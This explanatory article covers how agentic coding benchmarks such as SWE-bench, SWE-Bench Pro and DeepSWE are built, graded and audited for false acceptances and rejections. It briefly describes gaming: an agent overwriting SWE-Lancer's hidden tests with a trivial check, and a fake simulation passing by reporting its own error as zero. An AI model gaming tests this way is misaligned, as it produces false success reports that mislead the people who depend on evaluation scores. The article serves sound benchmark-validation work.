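# Validating agentic coding benchmarks: grader audits, harness controls and agreement with expert judgement

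## What an agentic coding benchmark consists of and what its scores are used to claim

An agentic coding benchmark is a fixed set of software problems for measuring how well AI agents program. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, read files and edit code over many steps. For each problem, the agent receives a written request and a copy of a code repository (the files that make up a software project). It changes the code, and a program then marks the result pass or fail, usually by running tests that the agent has not seen. The score is the share of problems the agent passes. Older coding tests had a much smaller scope. HumanEval, a standard one before agents, has 164 self-contained exercises, most of which take a few lines of code.

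Model announcements now regularly include scores on agentic benchmarks. OpenAI also uses some of these scores as part of the evidence for its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). SWE-bench is the best-known family of these benchmarks, and most of the field's terms come from it.

### One task from request to score

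*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report faults there as issues, and developers submit fixes as pull requests, which are bundles of changes that often include new tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, discarded every candidate where no test went from failing to passing, and ended with 2,294 tasks.

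One of these, astropy-14365, comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user complained that Astropy's reader for QDP files, a format for tables of data, accepts commands only in capitals, and asked for that rule to be removed. People often type these files by hand, and the QDP program itself ignores case, so a file containing the line "read serr 1 2" is valid, but it crashes Astropy. The text of this issue is the request, and the repository snapshot is Astropy as it stood just before the fix.

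The agent gets nothing else, but the task record holds more:

- The gold patch is the developers' own fix. (A patch is a text file that lists lines to remove and lines to add.) Here it changes two lines of one file. One change makes the pattern that recognises commands ignore case, and the other lets a lower-case "no" mark a missing value, as "NO" already did.
- The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in. This task has one.
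- The pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the fix, and so catch submissions that break something else. This task has eight; the median in SWE-bench is 51.

The harness is the software that connects the model to the repository. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues used one that only put the issue and some source files into a prompt and took a single patch in reply. A current harness runs a loop in which the model issues a command, receives the output and then issues another. The research organisation Epoch AI describes its harness on the page *SWE-bench Verified*. It provides a command line and two editing tools, blocks network access, deletes all project history later than the issue because that history contains the human fix, and stops the model when it exceeds a limit on the amount of text read and written.

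When the agent stops, the grader resets the repository to the snapshot, installs the software, adds the hidden test files, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries once to repair its formatting, and if it still does not apply, the submission scores zero. A submission gets full credit if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and zero otherwise. A test missing from the log counts as failed.

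On the Astropy task, Claude 2 found the right pattern but changed its capitals to lower case. This only reversed the fault, because the new pattern no longer matched commands in capitals. The submission failed the fail-to-pass test and some of the regression tests, so it was fairly graded as a fail. Claude 2 passed 1.96% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, or about 45, which was the best result of 2023.

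### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

The grader checks whether certain tests pass, but a submission can pass them without doing what the task asks, or do what the task asks and still fail them.

| | The submission does what the task asks | The submission does not do what the task asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Grader fails it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

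Many papers call a false acceptance a false positive and a false rejection a false negative.

False rejections typically arise when a hidden test checks for something that was not in the request. OpenAI gives the example of scikit-learn-14520, where a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read, so code that simply makes the setting work would fail. False acceptances arise when tests check too little, because the tests in a pull request cover the case its author had in mind and code that handles this case may fail in others.

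It can also be unclear whether a submission did what the user asked. Suppose a submission to the Astropy task made all commands case-insensitive but still required a capital "NO" for missing values. The user wrote about "commands", and deciding whether "NO" is one requires knowledge of QDP. Any count of grading errors depends on many small judgements like this.

A pass rate also doesn't show how many verdicts the grader got wrong. Suppose an agent truly solves 60 of 100 tasks. If the grader wrongly fails six of those 60 and wrongly passes six of the other 40, the score is still 60%, even though 12 verdicts are wrong.

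### Task validity and outcome validity

Even a benchmark with no wrong verdicts can mislead, because an agent may succeed at a task without the ability the task is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *outcome validity*, which means that a positive verdict is equivalent to success at the task, from *task validity*, which means that success at the task is equivalent to having the target ability. A score is evidence of ability only if the benchmark has both.

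In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, a flaw in the task setup meant that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. The tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach, and the password did not prevent anyone from overwriting the contents. An agent could therefore replace the tests with one that only checks whether 1 equals 1. A less obvious problem of the same kind occurs when an agent remembers the published fix from its training data. The code is correct and the grader is right to pass it, but the score no longer measures problem-solving.

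Zhu and colleagues turned the distinction into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no items on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They applied it to ten agent benchmarks chosen for popularity, only about half of which concern programming. Seven had flawed outcome checks, seven had flawed tasks, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. These counts include any benchmark with at least one flaw, so they give little indication of how far off a given score is. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points, while WebArena, which tests website tasks, overstated performance by between 1.4% and 5.2%. One section of OSWorld understated performance by 28 points because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

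The two kinds of validity can be hard to separate. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is that nothing changes. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity in their introduction but list it under broken outcome checks in their findings. Asking both questions about a benchmark matters more than which label a problem gets. Benchmark builders still use the checklist to do this. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) introduces a new benchmark and includes a section that goes through the checklist's three parts and reports the main gap, a missing human baseline.

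### From SWE-bench to DeepSWE

The short history of these benchmarks is mostly one of attempts to repair the links that Zhu and colleagues describe.

| Date | Event | Tasks | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 2,294 | Issues and pull requests in 12 Python repositories |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | The part of SWE-bench that passed human review |
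| September 2025 | SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865, of which 731 public | Code changes in 41 repositories, with rewritten requests |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws support from SWE-bench Verified | | |
| July 2026 | OpenAI withdraws support from SWE-Bench Pro | | |
| 2026 | DeepSWE | 113 | Written from scratch for 91 repositories |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to address false rejections. It hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how the SWE-bench family also expanded to other programming languages and to issues that contain images.

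By 2025 models were passing most of SWE-bench Verified, and the data company Scale AI built a harder successor. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) kept only substantial changes; the average gold patch is 107 lines across four files, against 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. To avoid rejecting correct solutions, they added a list of requirements to each request and specified any function names the tests depend on. To keep solutions out of training data, they used public code only if its licence discourages commercial reuse, and bought private code from start-ups.

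In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because it had tests that reject correct code and models had seen the solutions in training. The same post recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI retracted that recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The Stack dates the retraction to 8 July in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the company named no replacement. OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose, arguing that tests in a pull request are meant to check one particular change and are a poor standard for judging other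 solutions.

Datacurve's DeepSWE is a benchmark of that sort. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects concerned, and its hand-written graders check what the program does and allow any implementation. One task, described in DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to extend a small programming language so that a range can skip elements. DeepLearning.AI says the tasks come from private code bases, while Epoch AI says they come from open-source repositories. The example task names a project on GitHub, which fits Epoch AI's account better.

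### Level, order and trend

People use the resulting scores to support three different claims: that an agent solves a certain share of such tasks, such as 60%, that one agent is better than another, and that agents are improving by a certain amount per year. The same score can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

The level is the most demanding claim. It requires false acceptances and false rejections to be either rare or known well enough to correct for, and it requires a clear idea of what "such tasks" are. When OpenAI moved GPT-4o from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 16% to 33.2% with no change to the model. Some of the rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which points to the removal of impossible ones. The new score still describes a narrow kind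 of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small repairs to well-known Python code, but not that it can do software engineering in general. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 passed 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from start-ups' private code, which suggests how much a score might fall on other code.

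Many grading errors can leave the ranking of two agents unchanged, since a faulty test that fails both of them lowers both scores equally. The ranking becomes unreliable when something helps one agent more than the other, such as memory of the solutions or a better harness. OpenAI cites GPT-4 scores on a subset of SWE-bench that range from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. For this reason, the SWE-bench team keeps two rankings, one of complete systems and one in which every model runs in the same minimal harness. Companies' own announcements rarely allow models to be compared in the same harness. Marie (2026) observed in September, in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, that the published scores alone would put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in agentic coding. He did not believe this ranking because the companies disclose so little about their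 harnesses, prompts and tools.

The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. On SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 finished ahead of GPT-5 by 0.9 points, which is six or seven tasks out of 731. On the private code the order reversed, and GPT-5 led by 15.7% to 9.1%. The public gap is probably too small to rank the two models.

To measure a trend, the tasks, grader and harness have to stay the same while the models change. A constant grading error does limited harm here, but a change of harness can look like progress. Epoch AI rebuilt its harness in February 2026, saw scores rise significantly, and now leaves the earlier results off its default chart. Trends are also harder to read near the top of the scale. Once models pass nearly all the sound tasks, the ones they still fail are disproportionately faulty, and scores level off even if the models keep improving. The best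 score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI dropped it, and this slowdown led the company to ask whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro appeared to rise much faster. OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. But Deng and colleagues' table for the same 731 tasks already lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%, and measured from that score the gain is about 37 points instead of 57. Different run settings may well explain the gap between the two starting scores, but in that case about a third of the apparent progress could also be due to settings.

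## Testing the grader with submissions whose verdict is known

Anyone who can run a benchmark's grader can test it before scoring any models. The least demanding test uses control submissions, whose correct verdicts the tester already knows. The tester grades each one in the environment that the models will use and investigates every verdict that differs from the known answer. This mostly requires computing time. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the SWE-bench Verified grader 11,574 times in about 69 container-hours, or 21 seconds per run. (A container is an isolated copy of a task's software environment.) At that speed, six control runs for each of the 500 tasks take about 18 hours in one container, and much less with several running at once.

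| Control submission | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict points to |
|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | Pass | Missing dependencies, tests that need the network, too little memory |
| Empty patch | Fail | Tests that pass on the old code, or a task that rewards doing nothing |
| Another task's patch | Fail | A grader that rewards any plausible-looking change |
| Half of the gold patch | Usually fail | Tests that cover only part of the request |
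| Gold patch minus one change | Usually fail | A single requirement that no test checks |
| Any of these, graded again | Same as before | Tests that fail at random, or a grader that alters what it measures |

Part of a gold patch is sometimes enough to resolve the issue, because developers often bundle a fix with changes that nobody requested. A person therefore has to review any incomplete patch that passes before counting it as a grader error.

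### The gold patch

A grader that fails the developers' own fix will probably fail correct work by models too. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) describes several attempts to get the developers' fixes, or gold patches, for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to pass the grader. In the first attempt, 454 passed. Downloading the official environments again raised this to 481, and proxy settings on the group's corporate network caused some of the remaining failures. The group then moved outside that network and graded every gold patch ten times. In these runs, 491 patches passed every time, two passed nine times out of ten and seven never passed, for an average of 492.8. The score for a perfect set of submissions therefore rose by almost eight percentage points between the first attempt and the last.

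Gold-patch pass rates differ between groups. Epoch AI could not get 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to run reliably on its infrastructure, typically because the tests need network access or the listed dependencies conflict with the repository version, so it scores models on the remaining 484. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited official graders to get trustworthy verdicts for evaluating AI-written graders. They tested 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times, and every gold patch passed. Because a pass rate describes only one installation of a benchmark, a published rate is no substitute for running the control on another installation.

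Developers often leave out the tasks that fail this check, but the number varies. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. This hardly matters for most models. Epoch AI calculates that dropping its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points. In the worst case, where a model solves every other task and none of the 16, the difference is 3.2 points, which is enough to reorder models with close scores.

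The effect can be far larger on less-used benchmarks. FeatBench has 156 tasks that ask for new features. When the Centre for Software Excellence ran its evaluation software as released, only 37.31% of gold patches passed on average. About a third of the tasks come from one project, Conan, where every gold patch failed, apparently because of a build setting. A first round of repairs raised the gold-patch rate to 83.33% and GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.03%. The group later moved the benchmark to a different evaluation platform, adjusted memory limits, changed how the tests run and removed one task, after which 99.81% of gold patches passed.

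Reference solutions also fail in GSO and SWE-Perf, two benchmarks that measure how much a change speeds up a program. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 4 of 102 tasks in GSO and 2 of 140 in SWE-Perf did not produce a usable score in every run.

### Empty and unrelated patches

An empty patch rarely passes a coding grader, because it fails the fail-to-pass tests by definition. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that it fails on all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of Scale AI's benchmark. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, checks each test individually. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, every test has to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one. Vetto, which released its own set of such tasks, says it found defects in the original set despite this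 check.

The empty control matters more when a grader checks only the final state of a system. This is why an agent that did nothing could pass tasks in τ-bench. Zhang and colleagues found 23 tasks in its successor, τ²-bench, on which doing nothing still earns full marks.

Submitting another task's patch is most useful when a language model does the grading, because the model might pass code that only looks competent. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that an AI agent at Meta builds from the company's private code. A language model grades each submission by comparing it with the patch that Meta's developers merged. On 142 tasks, this grader passed every merged patch. It passed none of the patches that only added a comment, belonged to another task, or consisted of padding as long as the real patch. The padding result shows that the grader does not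 simply reward length.

### Incomplete patches

The same grader was less strict with half-finished work. When Shahidi and colleagues submitted only the first half of the files in the merged change, the grader passed the submission between 8% and 28% of the time. Some of these passes may be correct, if the first half of the files contained everything the description asked for.

Removing a single change is a more demanding test of the grader. For each DeepSWE task, Zhang and colleagues removed one hunk (a block of neighbouring lines that change together) of the gold patch at a time and graded what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these reduced patches still received full marks. They had already excluded seven of the 113 tasks, four because the gold patch did not get full marks in their environment and three because its verdict changed between runs.

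The figure of 36 out of 106 does not establish DeepSWE's rate of false acceptance, which auditors dispute. Zhang and colleagues count each reduced patch as wrong because part of it is missing, but this assumes that the request needs every hunk. When they removed single lines instead, 50 tasks had a reduced patch that got full marks, but on at least 18 of them the missing line was a comment or documentation. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 deliberately damaged solutions, but a closer check found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. Even a real gap in the tests affects scores only if agents submit work with the fault that the tests miss.

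On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues removed one added line from each task's gold patch, and the graders rejected the result on every task whose verdicts were stable. This doesn't show that those graders are stricter than DeepSWE's, because each had to reject only one damaged patch, whereas a DeepSWE grader had to reject the patch each time a different hunk was removed.

An author can also write wrong versions that each break a stated requirement, either by hand or with a model. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the first structurally valid test suites missed 271 of 1,307 such versions (20.7%). For each missed version, the AI agent that writes the tests then receives the broken requirement and a description of the incorrect behaviour, but not the code. Withholding the code makes it harder for the agent to write a test that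 catches only that version.

### The same submission, graded again

Repeated grading exposes flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Zhang and colleagues checked 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found two whose verdicts changed over three runs. The gold patch passed every time on both, so they found the instability only because they also graded the wrong patches repeatedly.

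Three runs usually won't reveal that a test fails at random one time in ten, because such a test has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing all three. The Centre for Software Excellence graded every gold patch in the partly repaired FeatBench 20 times, and only 66 of the 156 passed every time. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in web applications, reports its control results with their spread. Over three runs of 200 tasks, the check for the bug passed on 0.2% of the buggy versions and 99.8% of the fixed ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

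Stable verdicts can still be wrong. Ding and colleagues regraded 1,929 SWE-bench Verified submissions six times each and compared the results with the archived verdicts. Only two submissions gave varying results, but another 23 received the opposite of their archived verdict in all six runs. In seven of these cases, the list of required tests had been revised since the original grading. In nine, the tests fetch a web page that the isolated rerun could not reach. The other seven mismatches remain unexplained and did not occur on a second machine.

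A grader can also change the state it is checking. To find the correct final state, τ-bench's grader resets the customer database and replays the reference solution in it, but doesn't restore the database afterwards. The first verdict is unaffected, but *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) found that evaluation software which scores a session again after it has ended compares the reference solution with itself. Over 4,320 sessions, correcting this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. A tester can catch this fault by grading a known failure twice without rebuilding the environment.

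The code that runs the controls may itself be faulty. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the controls first gave wrong results because the script did not add the official tests before applying the patches. After the repair, all five gold patches passed and all five empty patches failed. A tester can check whether controls detect a broken grader by breaking the grader on purpose. Zhang and colleagues deleted one test from each SWE-bench Verified grader, and their controls exposed the deletion every time. Chen planted 63 defects of seven kinds in three evaluation setups and detected 56, but no check caught a grader that compared numbers too leniently.

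### Grading errors that looked like model failures

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 23 tasks in which agents either revive old software that no longer runs or write an engineering program from its specification. They checked the graders against reference implementations and confirmed that the untouched starting files fail every task. They still logged 28 grader defects while building and auditing the benchmark, including 24 false rejections and two false acceptances. They had first blamed the model for all but one of these defects.

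The balance between the two kinds of error probably depends partly on how people find them. People investigate failed submissions but pay little attention to wrong submissions that pass. Zhang and colleagues tested official graders with deliberately wrong submissions and found that most of the graders' errors were lenient.

Liu and colleagues developed two checks beyond the usual controls. The first, the achievability probe, is for tasks that accept numerical answers within a set tolerance. The tester solves every case with the method the specification prescribes and records the error. They found four tolerances that were too tight for the prescribed method, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would have failed. A gold control can miss this problem because the reference solution may use a different method or share assumptions with the grader.

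The second check compares independent solutions. In one task, three models computed identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which contained a scale factor that the specification never defined. Separate solutions rarely reach the same wrong number by chance, so such agreement is a good reason to inspect the task. It doesn't prove the reference wrong, since models can share a misunderstanding. In another case, four solutions agreed with each other, but the reference was correct. The code that generated the task had repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring its area, and the grading code had not.

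Comparing different models' submissions also helps when a reference program supplies the expected answers, because the gold control then compares the program with itself and cannot fail. One reference program had a timing error that contradicted an example in its specification. Liu and colleagues noticed the error only when three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference program's log. They recommend keeping a few expected answers worked out by hand.

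The more serious of the two false acceptances was in a fluid-flow simulation task. A 134-line program that simulated nothing received full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting one of its own error measures as zero. The grader used that reported number instead of calculating the error from the program's output.

### Correct designs other than the gold patch

Even when every control gives the right verdict, most correct submissions remain untested. The gold patch is only one of many possible correct solutions, and developers usually write the tests alongside it. Ding and colleagues ran both basic controls on 120 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro that at least one agent had solved. On 113 of them, the gold patch passed and the empty patch failed in all three runs. But when Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, they found 141 whose main defect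 was a test for a name, value or behaviour that the request never mentions. The gold patch passes such a test because the test checks for details of that patch.

The Meta grader has the same weakness, even though it graded every merged, empty and unrelated patch correctly. Experts reviewed 58 of its verdicts on agents' work and judged five wrong. All five were false rejections on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the merged patch.

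Ding and colleagues also produced the problem directly by rebuilding a grading setup for tasks in the programming language Go that works offline and contains only the libraries the gold patch needs. It passed the gold patch on all 11 tasks. They then submitted 15 other patches that the official grader had accepted, and the offline setup rejected six. On one task, patches from three models each relied on a library version that the gold patch did not use, so the grader could not build the code. All six rejected patches passed once the researchers supplied the libraries each one required. They had picked the 11 tasks because the gold patch for each changes a dependency, so six out of 15 is not an estimate of how common the fault is elsewhere.

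A tester can add correct alternative solutions to the controls, but the ones that are easy to write stay close to the gold patch. In τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues added a harmless step to the reference solution, such as an extra database lookup, and no grader rejected the result. When Dan and colleagues repaired unclear requests in SWE-Bench Pro, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch write a solution from the new text alone. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This gives one independent design per repaired request, but it takes much more work than the other controls. The project's review took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours.

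## Finding correct solutions that the grader rejects

The correct solutions that control submissions miss are mostly among the models' failed submissions, so auditors have to compare the tests, and often the failures, with what the request asked for. *Relic* (2026) gives a rule for this comparison: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." If a request asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, a hidden test may use a JSON file the agent has never seen. But if the request asks for JSON and CSV support, a hidden test for YAML adds a requirement the agent could not have known about.

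### Unstated details and unrequested behaviour

OpenAI published one example of each of the two main causes. The first, pylint-4551, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation. The request never mentions this function, but the hidden test file imports it by name. If a submission has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, so the submission fails all of them even if it draws the diagrams correctly.

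The second, sympy-18199, comes from the mathematics library SymPy. Its function nthroot_mod finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the root 0 when that remainder is 0. The developers fixed this and two other reported issues in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only this report. OpenAI often saw models fix the reported fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

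In the Pylint task, the agent may have done all the work but chosen a different name. Adding one line to the request would make the task fair. The SymPy task would need two more requirements, which would make it larger.

Gaps like these were known before the 2026 audits. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites the developers of Agentless, a repair system, who inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. They judged that 10% of the requests left out necessary information, such as a function name or an exact string.

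A grader can also reject correct work when both the request and the tests are sound. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, every correct solution has to update a sample configuration file, and the hidden tests come with their own changes to the same file. The old grader applied those changes on top of the agent's and failed when the two conflicted. Dan and colleagues found that such conflicts caused 44 runs by two models to fail. No runs failed this way after they changed the grader to restore the original files before applying the tests' changes.

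### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's first audit started from the failures of o3, one of its reasoning models. The company ran o3 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and when one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

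- 35.5%, or 49 tasks, had tests that enforce unstated implementation details, as in the Pylint example. OpenAI called these narrow tests.
- 18.8%, or 26 tasks, had tests for behaviour that the request does not describe, as in the SymPy example. OpenAI called these wide tests.
- 5.1%, or seven tasks, had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the reviewers were right about those 82, 16.4% is a lower bound for the whole benchmark, because this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. False rejections are probably rarer among those. o3 passed them consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model is likely to write, though they could still reject a different correct design.

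If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left only 2.7 percentage points for improvement. The limit is not strict, however, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model remembered details of the published fixes.

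Repeated failure is a good reason to inspect a task but does not prove it faulty. The engineers found no material flaw in 56 of the 138 tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a larger example from a benchmark with 4,404 specifications. The benchmark includes only specifications that three models from different developers all judged to contain everything needed to pass the hidden tests. These include 575 that no blind attempt had ever solved. The reviewing models had seen the hidden tests, though, which could make a vague specification look clearer to them than it would to an agent.

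### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's second audit covered all 731 public tasks and used a different procedure. An automated filter first processed each task's instructions, tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then examined these 286 in two parallel reviews.

In the first review, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked inside each task's repository, where they could run tests, read the surrounding code and study how models had failed. Repository access matters because a request that looks vague on its own may be clear to someone who knows the project's conventions. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

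In the second review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinion from the request, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis or a model's transcript. Disagreements and uncertain cases were investigated further. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's published estimate of about 30% lies between the two reviews' results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both counts omit any flaws the filter missed.

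OpenAI sorted the problems into four main categories, three of which lead mostly to false rejections.

| Defect | What is wrong | Usual wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests accept only one implementation, based on details missing from the request | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests check a requirement that the request omits and an agent cannot reasonably infer | False rejection |
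| Misleading prompt | The request describes the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |

The first two are new names for the narrow and wide tests of the February audit. "Underspecified prompt" describes the same mismatch as "wide test" but places the fault in the request instead of the test.

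One misleading prompt concerns the entries in a book's table of contents. It specifies the text format down to the spacing, and its examples begin with one space. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the examples exactly fails the task.

### How models pass broken tasks

Some tasks judged broken can still be passed. About 30% of these 731 tasks are judged broken, yet the top score is 80.3%, or 587 passes. The agents counted 531 sound tasks, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, which raises that minimum to 105.

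Some defects, such as low-coverage tests, make a task easier, but too few tasks have low-coverage tests to explain the score. The agents flagged about 30 such tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) and the engineers about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose main defect was that the request revealed parts of the solution or the tests. One request specified which block of code to change in which function.

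A model can also guess a missing detail. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examined 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the gold patch and the hidden tests share newly introduced names. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 38 of them without any hint about those names. In the same study, a language model rated how hard each name is to work out, from 0 (stated in the issue) to 3 (chosen freely by the developers). The average was 1.88, close to the score of 2 for names that conventions narrow down. Experienced programmers often guess such names correctly, as do models trained on a lot of code. Other passes may come from remembering or looking up the published fix.

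A pass on an unfair task therefore partly reflects how well the model predicts the original developers' habits. An audit that looks only at tasks every model fails will miss unfair tasks that some models pass by guessing those habits.

### Automated audits

DefUse, the method in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, takes the least compute of the automated checks because it needs no model runs. It compares the gold patch with the changes to the tests and lists each new name that one defines and the other uses. It would list get_annotation, because the patch defines that function and the tests import it. It omits names that appear only in the patch, since an agent can change them without affecting the tests.

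DefUse found such names in 66 of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, chosen because two older methods had found names to disclose in all of them. The benchmark's requests already specify many of these names, so the result does not mean that half of the tasks are unfair. To test whether the missing details matter, the study removed the benchmark's added specifications and gave models only the listed names, with each one's type, file and, for functions, inputs. On the 68 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's passes rose from 38 to 50, DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 7 to 20 and MiniMax M2.5's from 2 to 10. All three improved, but the exact gains are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per setting. With the names alone, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37 tasks, no improvement on the original 38, which suggests that it was missing the other interface details.

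This kind of check cannot find a mismatch in an exact value, such as the extra space in the table-of-contents task. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a method that could find some of these contradictions. One AI agent writes an executable specification from the request and the code without seeing the tests. Another agent translates the tests into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A third component connects the two and can then prove that any program matching the specification must fail a particular test. If the first agent misread the request, however, the method can report a contradiction that doesn't exist.

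Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) present a more general tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They applied it to 168 benchmarks in nine fields, including 24 coding benchmarks. One agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's instructions, tests, environment and solution are. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main audit, inspects these files and reports problems with the instructions, environment or evaluation. For each problem, it must cite supporting files and propose a fix. In static mode, the second agent reads only the task materials, while in trajectory mode it also reads records of agents' attempts and the resulting test output.

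The auditor rates a problem's severity by estimating whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given only the request, could write a solution that the tests accept. A clear but difficult task scores 0. A gap that a competent developer could close with deliberate effort scores 1, and a gap that no expertise could close scores 2, which counts as a major issue. In static mode, the tool found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across all fields and in 14.1% of the coding tasks. It found them in 21 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 85 of 731 in SWE-Bench Pro, well below OpenAI's counts.

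Wang and colleagues checked the tool against problems that other people had found. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed fixes for 22 tasks. Four fixes were routine, and the other 18 tasks contained 21 separate issues. In trajectory mode, the tool found 14 of the 21 issues, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged both of OpenAI's published examples, the Pylint and SymPy tasks, without searching the web, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI had chosen them as clear illustrations.

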